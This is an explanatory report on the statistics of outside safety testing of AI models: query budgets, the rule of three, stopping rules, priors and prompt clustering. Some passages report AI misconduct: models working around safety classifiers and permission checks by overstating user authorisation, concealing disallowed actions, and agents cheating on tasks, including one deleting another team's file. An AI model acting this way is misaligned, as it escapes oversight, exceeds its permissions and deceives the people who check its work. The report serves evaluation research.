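# Query budgets and rate limits in outside testing for rare AI model failures

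## Why rare failures matter and what an outside tester can see

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a text input, called a prompt. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell the use of their models over the internet, and outside testers, who are people or organisations that don't work for a model's developer, test the models for harmful behaviour. A model might give a recipe for a poison, or delete a database while working as an agent, which means carrying out a task in many steps with software tools. Outside testers can usually only send prompts and read the replies, and every reply costs money and counts against limits that the developer sets. These constraints hardly matter for common failures, because a few hundred prompts will turn them up, but how much a tester can learn about rare failures depends on how many replies the tester can get.

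### The arithmetic of scale

Take a failure that occurs once in a million replies. A tester who sends a thousand prompts will almost certainly not see it, while a service that answers a billion prompts a day will produce it about a thousand times a day. If each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n replies are fine. With p at one in a million and n at 1,000, the result is 0.001, so 999 such tests in 1,000 would find nothing. With n at a billion, the chance that every reply is fine has more than 430 zeros after the decimal point. At least one failure is then a practical certainty, and the expected number, n times p, is 1,000.

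The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. The paper approximates the formula above as n times p, which is 1. That is the average number of failures per day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have none and others have two or three. The approximation works only when n times p is far below 1.

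A billion replies a day is a realistic figure for a widely used AI service. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with services that process billions a day, and use has grown since. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users at the end of July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026). Users also send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than they did at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

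Safety training is part of the reason that the remaining failures are rare. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this training makes undesirable replies atypical, pushing them into the tails of the model's output distribution, where developers may never see them before release.

Developers sometimes find such failures in their own traffic. Anthropic monitors its employees' use of its models, and in September 2026 it described cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's published report on its testing of an earlier model, describes a more troubling behaviour. In under 0.001% of interactions, early versions of that model took actions they appeared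 to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal them. An outsider who drew a thousand replies under exactly the same conditions would have had a less than 10% chance of seeing any of the workarounds and at most about a 1% chance of seeing the concealment.

Rare failures matter most when one instance can do serious harm, such as when an agent leaks private data or makes an irreversible financial transaction. A thousand clumsy answers in a billion do little harm. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if a billion people keep agents running, even a failure that occurs once in a billion runs can happen many times.

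### What the tester sends and what comes back

The models discussed here are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, on their own servers. Customers' programs send prompts and receive replies through an API (application programming interface), so a tester can automate thousands of requests. A person who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, contrast this with grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access, which lets the tester see all of the model's internal computations and retrain the model.

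The model writes its reply in tokens, which average about four characters of English text and are also the units in which providers measure and bill use. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step, so the same prompt can give different replies. Suppose that after some harmful request the model gives a probability of 0.9999 to tokens that open a refusal and 0.0001 to tokens that open a helpful answer. About one in ten thousand people who send the request will get the start of a helpful answer instead of a refusal. The number of possible replies is enormous. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, an old model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of only ten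 tokens.

One output drawn in this way is a sample. When the model acts as an agent, a sample is one complete run. A grader, which can be a person, a simple program or another model, then decides whether the sample is a failure. In part of their work, Jones and colleagues used a program that checked for the word "bleach" to judge whether a reply about chlorine gas held useful instructions. Angell and colleagues used a model trained to score replies for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as a failure.

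Repeated sampling can bring out harmful replies that a single reply per request misses. Angell and colleagues gave five small models, whose weights anyone can download, 313 plainly harmful requests from a public test set, with no tricks added to get around the models' training. They first took one reply per request with random sampling turned off, so that the model always chose its most probable token. They then turned random sampling on and took 10,000 replies per request. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

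Grader errors may account for some of that rise. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in ten thousand, a request that the model always refuses still has a 63% chance of having at least one of 10,000 replies flagged as harmful. But the same grader flagged no replies for 82% of the requests put to Olmo, so false alarms cannot account for most of the rise in Llama unless the grader errs far more often on Llama's replies. The exact percentages are weak evidence about today's largest models, which are much bigger than the models tested and have had different safety training. The experiment also took more than three million samples per model, which the researchers could draw because they had the weights.

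### Rare prompts and rare replies

A failure can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because ordinary prompts trigger it only once in a great many samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top-ranked one. This is a pure case of the first kind, because the input alone determines the top-ranked token. Yang and colleagues instead fix one prompt and study how often randomly sampled tokens lead to the failure.

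The two kinds of rarity can give the same failure rate and still call for different tests. The failure rate is the probability that one sample, drawn from a stated set of prompts under stated settings, shows the harmful behaviour. Suppose two models both fail on one sample in a million across a very large pool of prompts. Model A fails every time, but only on one prompt in a million. Model B can fail on any prompt, but does so only once in a million samples. In service they would produce the same number of failures a day. Suppose a tester picks a thousand prompts from the pool and samples each a thousand times, for a million samples in all. The chance of seeing a failure is 63% with Model B but only 0.1% with Model A, because Model A fails only if a triggering prompt is among the thousand, and repeating the other prompts can't reveal the failure. If the tester used the million samples on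 a million different prompts instead, the chance would be 63% for both models.

Real models lie somewhere between A and B. Jones and colleagues describe this mixture by giving each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour when sampled once. The failure rate is the average of these probabilities over the set of prompts. They found that many prompts have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, often below 1%, and that much of the risk tends to come from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The other prompts can still cause harm when there are many of them. If n users send n different prompts, the chance that all the replies are fine is the product of (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i, and over enough prompts that product can become small even when no pᵢ is large.

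Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, can shift its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. A tester who has sampled one wording ten thousand times has therefore learned a good deal about that wording but much less about the request. A low probability also does little to stop a malicious user. Someone who uses a script to send the same request ten thousand times has a 63% chance of getting a reply that occurs once in ten thousand, if nobody stops the account first.

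### Three kinds of outside tester

How many samples a tester can draw, and from which version of the model, depends on the tester's standing with the developer.

Most outside testers are ordinary customers who pay by the token and test the public version of a model with its safeguards in place. These safeguards are the refusal training, classifiers and routing rules that block harmful use. Charnock and colleagues argue that the safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that rate limits, the provider's caps on requests or tokens per minute, may keep a tester from reaching statistically significant results. Customers also cannot test a model before its release, when their findings could still change the decision to release it.

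Testing with the safeguards on is the right way to learn what the public will encounter, but a blocked request reveals little about what the model would do if the safeguards failed. The safeguards can also block requests on subjects that are far from dangerous. In the comments under *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, a researcher who does strategy and conceptual work reports that safeguards had blocked Claude Fable "reasonably often" in about five days of use.

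Approved researchers have applied to the developer and been accepted. Some receive credits, a prepaid allowance of API use, and test much the same product as paying customers. Others pass a check of identity and purpose and get a version with fewer safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a comparable programme for cybersecurity. The developer decides which subjects these programmes cover, and a commenter under the forum post knew of none that would lift the restrictions on AI research, the subject some safety testers most need to examine. Approved researchers still normally have only black-box access.

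Contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the developer, often before release. They include METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and conduct, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They may get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or see the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The terms vary widely by evaluator and model. According to the comments under the same post, OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release, while Apollo at that time had no access to a version of Fable without its restrictions on AI research.

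These agreements also limit testing time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. At a fixed sampling rate, testing for one working week instead of four cuts the number of samples to a quarter. Some agreements allow more time. When Anthropic brought in METR in 2026 after a series of security incidents involving its models, the initial agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

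*Model access for third-parties* ranks cost and rate limits only fourth among five causes of the gap between insiders and outsiders, behind models that developers never release, models they release late, and safeguards. That ranking concerns outsiders who want to use the models to speed up their own research, and the author expects donors to cover their bills. Searching for rare failures, by contrast, takes hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, most of which show no failure. If no sample fails, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below some figure, which falls as the number of samples grows. Anyone who runs such a test, or has to judge a claim based on one, therefore needs to know how low a failure rate an outsider can rule out, and how much that depends on money, time, the developer's limits and its permission.

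## How many clean samples rule out a given failure rate

A clean result is a test in which no sample fails. A model that seldom fails will often produce one by luck, so a clean result can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. By convention, testers set that bound at the rate where the chance of a clean result falls to 5%.

### The rule of three

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean samples at failure rate p, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

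n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, the tester divides ln 0.05 (−2.996) by ln 0.99 (−0.01005). The result is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 clean samples.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, differing by only half a percent at 1 in 100, so the formula simplifies to 2.996/p, or about 3/p. Conversely, n clean samples put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. At exactly 30, the rule gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%.

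| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples for 95% confidence | Clean samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 | 46,051,700 |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence replaces ln 0.05 with ln 0.01, which multiplies the required number of clean samples by 1.54. Going from 95% to 99.9% multiplies it by 2.3. These increases are fairly small compared with the tenfold increase needed to rule out a failure rate one-tenth as high. To rule out a failure as rare as the concealment by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an outside tester would need at least 300,000 clean samples. These counts assume that samples are independent and that the grader catches every failure, and real tests usually fall somewhat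 short of both assumptions.

### What the 95% means

A 95% confidence level means that if a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most 5% of tests with 2,995 samples will come out clean. So a tester who reports "below 1 in 1,000" only after a clean test will wrongly pass at most one in twenty of the models at or above that rate.

Having 95% confidence in this sense is different from having a 95% probability that the tested model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 990 have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and 10 never fail. About 50 of the 990 will pass by luck, and so will the 10 that never fail, so about five out of six clean results will come from models that fail too often. To calculate a probability for one model, the tester has to start with some belief about how often models of that kind fail.

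The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 3,000 clean samples, the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000, a hundred times lower, or zero. Some people avoid an estimate of zero by assuming that the next sample will be the first failure, which gives 1/(n + 1) after n clean samples. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) shows that this figure has a confidence of only 63% as an upper bound.

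A new product with a clean test record can still have a much higher risk than the one it replaces. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, repeat Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. Likewise, if a developer reports no failures in 167 prompts, the upper bound on the new model's failure rate is 1.8%, even if the previous model's known rate was fairly low.

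Testing for many kinds of harm at once adds another problem. If a tester checks twenty kinds, each at 95% confidence, and the model's true failure rate is exactly at the limit for all twenty, there is a 64% chance that at least one test comes out clean by luck. Publishing only the clean results would then wrongly suggest that the model's failure rate for those harms is below the limit.

### After one or more failures

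Once a sample fails, the rule of three no longer applies, but the reasoning behind it does. The tester looks for the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer, where k is the number actually seen, drops to 5%. For n samples this means solving

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

for p, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper-Pearson or exact bound, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. Scholz gives a shortcut for a spreadsheet: BETAINV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) returns the bound directly. In his worked case, 12 failures in 1,600 trials, the observed rate is 0.75% and the upper bound is 1.21%.

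For small failure rates, the upper bound is close to a constant divided by the number of samples. The constant depends on how many failures were seen. It is 3.00 with no failures, 4.74 with one, 6.30 with two, 7.75 with three and 10.5 with five. One failure in 3,000 samples therefore raises the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

The same method gives a lower bound, the rate at which the chance of seeing k failures or more is 5%. For one failure in 3,000 samples, it is about 1 in 58,000. A single failure proves that the model can fail, but it leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of more than 90. Reading "one failure in 3,000" as "a failure rate of 1 in 3,000" therefore greatly overstates how precisely the rate is known.

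Scholz remarks that a tester who plans for zero failures has to "hope for the best". A model that fails once in 10,000 samples on average, a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit, still has a 26% chance of producing at least one failure in 2,995 samples and so failing the test. The tester can instead decide beforehand to draw about 4,740 samples and accept up to one failure. This takes 58% more samples, but the same model then fails the test only 8% of the time, and a model right at the limit still fails it 95% of the time.

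### Why the stopping rule must come first

Choosing the sample size beforehand matters a great deal. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 samples, sees one failure, and only then decides to continue to 4,740. If no second failure occurs, the exact bound on the failure rate is back under 1 in 1,000 and the tester reports success. If one does, the tester continues to about 6,300 and tries again.

Each of these bounds would be correct if the tester had looked at the data only once. Looking repeatedly gives a bad model several chances to pass. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing at the first look. Its chance of having passed rises to 7.6% by the second look and 9.4% by the third, and continues to rise as long as the tester keeps extending the test. Restarting from scratch is worse. A tester who repeats the whole 2,995-sample test until one run is clean has a better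 than even chance of passing that model within 14 attempts.

The stopping rule can change the bound even when two testers have identical records. Suppose both get 2,999 clean samples followed by one failure. The first tester planned to take 3,000 samples, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 630. The second planned to stop at the first failure, so the relevant probability is that of getting 2,999 clean samples in a row. The rule of three therefore applies and gives a bound of 1 in 1,000. A reader who sees only "one failure in 3,000" can't tell which bound is right.

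A tester who wants the option of a second look can split the 5% error probability between the two looks in advance. If the first look gets 2.5%, it needs 3,688 clean samples instead of 2,995, and the tester can use the other 2.5% for an extension if a failure turns up. If the money runs out after 1,800 clean samples for reasons unrelated to the results, 3/1,800 is still a valid upper bound on the failure rate.

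### Starting from a prior belief

In a Bayesian analysis, the tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the samples. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a failures and b clean samples. After n more clean samples, it becomes Beta(a, b + n). The tester can then give a value that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below. Many people wrongly interpret the ordinary 95% confidence bound this way.

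When there are no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard way to express ignorance, and it gives about 1.9/n. For 3,000 clean samples, these bounds are about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,560. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors of the same family can bring the figure arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that none of these priors can count as objective here, and that all of them put half their probability on failure rates above 50%, which is unrealistic for a serious drug reaction.

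They prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. For the contrast agent, they centre it on the old agent's risk of 0.15% and set a 95% upper bound of 0.75% on the new agent's risk. After the 167 patients without a reaction, that bound falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule of three's 1.8%. Much of the difference comes from the prior, which had already put the bound at 0.75% before the first patient.

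An outside tester could build such a prior from the measured failure rate of a model's predecessor. The prior's reliability depends on how much the developer changed between versions, which outsiders often can't see. Readers who doubt it can substitute their own if the tester publishes the number of samples and failures alongside the conclusion. A Bayesian reader can also ignore the stopping rule, as long as the tester reports every sample, because the identical records of the two testers above lead to the same update.

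Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as a cautious guess in a later calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the false-positive rate. At that rate, and with a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, the chance that she was ill is 1.8%. Using the average rate from a prior based on expert advice, the chance is 5.3%. The upper bound made the danger look smaller because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive test less credible. A tester deciding whether a flagged reply is a real failure can make the same mistake by using an upper bound for the grader's false-positive rate.

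### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the problem in terms of two rival hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an elevated failure rate p. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is a number between 0 and 1. With r = 0.5 the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, which is the size of improvement that Kaur finds safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its chance under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

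Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

The updated odds that the model is dangerous are the prior odds multiplied by Λ₀. A value of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and 0.1 divides them by ten. For 520 clean prompts, with p at 1 in 1,000 and r at 0.5, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would still put the chance of the elevated rate at about 43%.

If the tester wants the odds to fall at least to a fraction τ of what they were, solving Λ₀ ≤ τ for n gives, for small p,

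n ≥ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

With τ at 0.05 and r at 0.5, this comes to 6/p, twice the rule of three. The rule of three uses only the chance of a clean result at rate p, which is 5% after 3/p samples. But a model with half the failure rate has only a 22% chance of a clean result of that length. The result is therefore unlikely under both hypotheses, and it cuts the odds by a factor of about 4.5, well short of 20. After 6/p samples the two chances are 0.25% and 5%, and the ratio reaches one twentieth. If the rival hypothesis is a model that never fails, r is zero and the count drops back to 3/p.

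The table shows how many clean samples are needed to cut the odds by each factor when r is 0.5. The number for a factor of 20 is calculated with Kaur's formula, and the others are from the paper.

| Cut in the odds of elevated risk | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
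| 20 times (τ = 0.05) | 595 | 5,987 | 59,911 | 599,142 |
| 100 times (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds of danger are O₀, the decision-maker should release only when the evidence cuts those odds to 1/L, so τ is 1/(L × O₀). A regulator who considers a bad release a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01. If the prior odds of danger are one to nine instead, the regulator needs about half as many samples.

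### The boundary and how firm it is

A fixed query budget limits how far even a clean result can shift the odds, and Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest failure rate at which N samples can still meet the chosen standard, roughly −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). With 100,000 samples, and r and τ both at 0.5, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the elevated rate is below that, even 100,000 clean samples cannot halve the odds that the model has the elevated rate rather than half of it.

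Kaur calls this impossible, which is correct under the stated conditions but depends heavily on them. Halving the odds is a weak standard, and with τ at 0.05 the boundary for the same budget rises to 6 in 100,000. The 100,000 samples are an assumed limit on what is feasible, and a tester with ten million would have a boundary a hundred times lower. A clean result below the boundary still gives an upper bound, since 100,000 clean samples rule out any rate above 3 in 100,000, but it can't separate two rates that are both too low for the test.

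If a stricter grader also counts borderline replies as failures, the elevated rate p goes up and the tester learns more from the same number of samples. This can move a harm back above the boundary. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, lies below the boundary, because the true rates are largely unmeasured.

The ceiling also applies to attacks that adapt to the model's replies, but each trial is then a whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts in one campaign, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Here p is the chance that a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and rp is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If these were 90% and 10%, for example, one failed campaign would shift the odds as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If both were 90%, a failed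 campaign would not shift the odds at all. To know how much a failed campaign should shift the odds, the tester must first try the method on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a check.

### One failure against a clean result

People often assume that a single failure outweighs any number of good replies. Kaur works out when this is true. Exactly one failure in n samples has a likelihood ratio of

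Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹

The factor 1/r in Λ₁ comes from the failure, which is more likely at the higher rate. The rest comes from the n − 1 good samples, which lower the ratio. In the earlier case of 520 prompts and a rate of 1 in 1,000, Λ₁ is 1.54 and Λ₀ is 0.77, so one failure changes the odds more than a clean result does. The two results are equally strong evidence at a rate of about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)). With r at 0.5, this is 1.33 in 1,000 for 520 prompts and about 7 in a million for 100,000 prompts. Below that rate, the failure is stronger evidence, and the gap widens as the rate falls. At 1 in 100,000, one failure in 520 prompts still nearly doubles the odds of danger, while a clean result hardly changes them.

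Above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. In Kaur's example of a 1% failure rate and 520 prompts, it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. However, both results favour the safer model in this example. A model with a 1% failure rate should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate two or three, so seeing only one is evidence for the safer model, as Kaur notes. A clean result outweighs a single failure that points to the less safe model only at failure rates between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

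These calculations concern the failure rate. One failure that the tester can reproduce and check is nearly enough to show that a model can produce a given harmful output at all, but no realistic number of good replies can show that it can't.

### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to eight published suites of test prompts and names five of them. The table shows what a clean result on each would mean. Where the paper doesn't give a figure, the table uses one calculated from the paper's formulas.

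| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean result | Chance that a model failing 1 in 1,000 gets a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1 in 84 | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1 in 105 | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1 in 134 | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 in 174 | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 12.2% |

The suites do worse at comparing two models. Kaur simulated tests in which one model fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, and counted how often a standard statistical test detected the difference. The statistical test detected it 14.9% of the time with XSTest's number of prompts, 22.6% with AdvBench's and 59.3% with SafetyBench's. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

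The audit compares the suites only by number of prompts, and Kaur assumes the failure rates instead of measuring them. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so a clean result on either has little bearing on how often a model gives harmful replies. AdvBench is the largest of the five named suites that does test for harmful replies, and its limit is 1 in 174.

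Kaur wrote the paper partly to argue that safety tests still have value. For a harm with an elevated rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts cuts the odds that the model has that rate by a factor of about 14. A model that fails that often would produce a clean result only 0.5% of the time. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out such a rate. A clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high, provided the prompts are a fair and reasonably independent sample of the requests that matter. The same result on 520 prompts becomes misleading when a developer uses it to suggest that a one-in-a-million harm is absent.

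Readers often can't check which of these a developer has done. In a preliminary review of nine published reports on leading models, Kaur found only one measured outcome with exact counts of both failures and trials.

### Failures common enough to measure

Many failures that people worry about today occur at rates far above these boundaries. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating means fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times,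 so each model goes through at least 125 runs.

The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four independent runs would catch the Google model cheating at least once with 98% probability. Catching Astra at least once with 95% probability would take 373 runs, which is still a small test compared with those in the first table.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar rates when it looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true rate, with 2.5% in each tail, is about 11% to 18%. AISI cautions that its automated monitor may have missed some cases and treats its rates as lower limits. Even so, a few hundred runs were enough to show that the model tried to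 cheat and roughly how often.

Ranking models that seldom cheat is much harder. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, but Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol, the second-best model in the tracker, scored 1.1%, compared with 0.8% for Astra. If those were the true rates, a tester would need about 13,000 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of confirming that Astra cheats less.

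## Choosing prompts, repeats and graders so that the count is valid

Gray Swan's cheating test uses only 25 scenarios for its 125 or more runs per model. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so five of them give less information about how often a model cheats in general than five runs of different scenarios would. The rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/n after n samples with no observed failures, assumes that the samples are independent, that they come from the set of prompts the claim is about, and that the grader catches every failure. If any of these assumptions is false, the real bound is usually higher than 3/n, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more.

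### Prompts against repeats

Suppose a tester picks K prompts at random from a large pool and samples each of them m times, for n = K × m samples in all. The value of the repeats depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), which measures how alike the results for one prompt are:

ρ = V / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the average elicitation probability over the pool and V is its variance across prompts. If all prompts have the same elicitation probability, ρ is 0 and a repeat is as informative as a new prompt. If each prompt either always or never elicits the failure, ρ is 1 and repeats add no information.

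Repeating prompts multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 prompts, 300 repeats each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 150.5, so the 30,000 samples count as about 199 independent samples. If none of the 30,000 is a failure, the upper bound on the pool's average failure rate is about 1.5%. More repeats would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed K/ρ, which is 200 here. Sampling 30,000 different prompts once each would lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

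The lower figure is valid for the average over the 100 prompts the tester used, but not for the pool they came from, which is usually what a reader wants to know about.

For rare failures the formula is an approximation, because it describes the variance of an average, while a clean result depends on the chance of seeing no failures. If a few prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, 300 repeats per prompt will expose any triggering prompt among the 100, and the exact bound is 1.5%, as the formula predicts. If the elicitation probabilities instead follow a beta distribution with the same ρ, many prompts fail occasionally, the repeats catch more of them, and the exact bound is about 0.5%. The formula does not understate the bound in either case.

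A bigger difficulty is that a test with no failures can't measure ρ, because there is nothing to correlate. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the elicitation probability of the prompt that produced a typical failure. If triggering prompts produce a failure only once in 1,000 samples, ρ is about 0.001 and the 30,000 samples count as about 23,000 independent ones. If they produce a failure every time, the samples count as only 100. A tester who doesn't know which case is closer should assume that ρ is 1 and count only the distinct prompts.

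Measurements from ordinary ability tests suggest that ρ is often high. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values of 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming test, so even unlimited repeats of one problem are worth at most 1.7 independent samples. Those values describe how often models solve problems, and ρ may be different for rare harms.

Different prompts can also be too alike. Qiu studied mathematics problems that share a template and differ only in details such as the numbers, in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026). The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem had its own template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Qiu could predict this increase quite well from a pilot on 15 other questions. A tester who asks a model to write a thousand variations on ten harmful requests has the same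 problem and should treat the ten requests as the clusters.

When new prompts are easy to produce, the best plan is therefore to sample many different ones once each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar plan for a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions caused most of the variance, so the budget went to new questions first, and to rewording existing ones only when no new ones were left.

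Repeats become worthwhile when a good prompt is expensive, as with an agent scenario that needs its own files and simulated users. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one sample, the most precise design for a fixed budget uses about

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

repeats per prompt. With c at 100, that is 10 repeats when ρ is 0.5 and about 100 when ρ is 0.01. Repeats are also the only way to learn how often one particular prompt fails, which matters if a malicious user might send it thousands of times.

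### Two studies that repeated the same prompts

Keita Broadwater, an independent researcher, tested this kind of repetition on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in a public test set. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), used about 225. Both papers compare the common practice of taking up to three samples per prompt with taking 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and setting it to 0 is meant to turn the randomness off.

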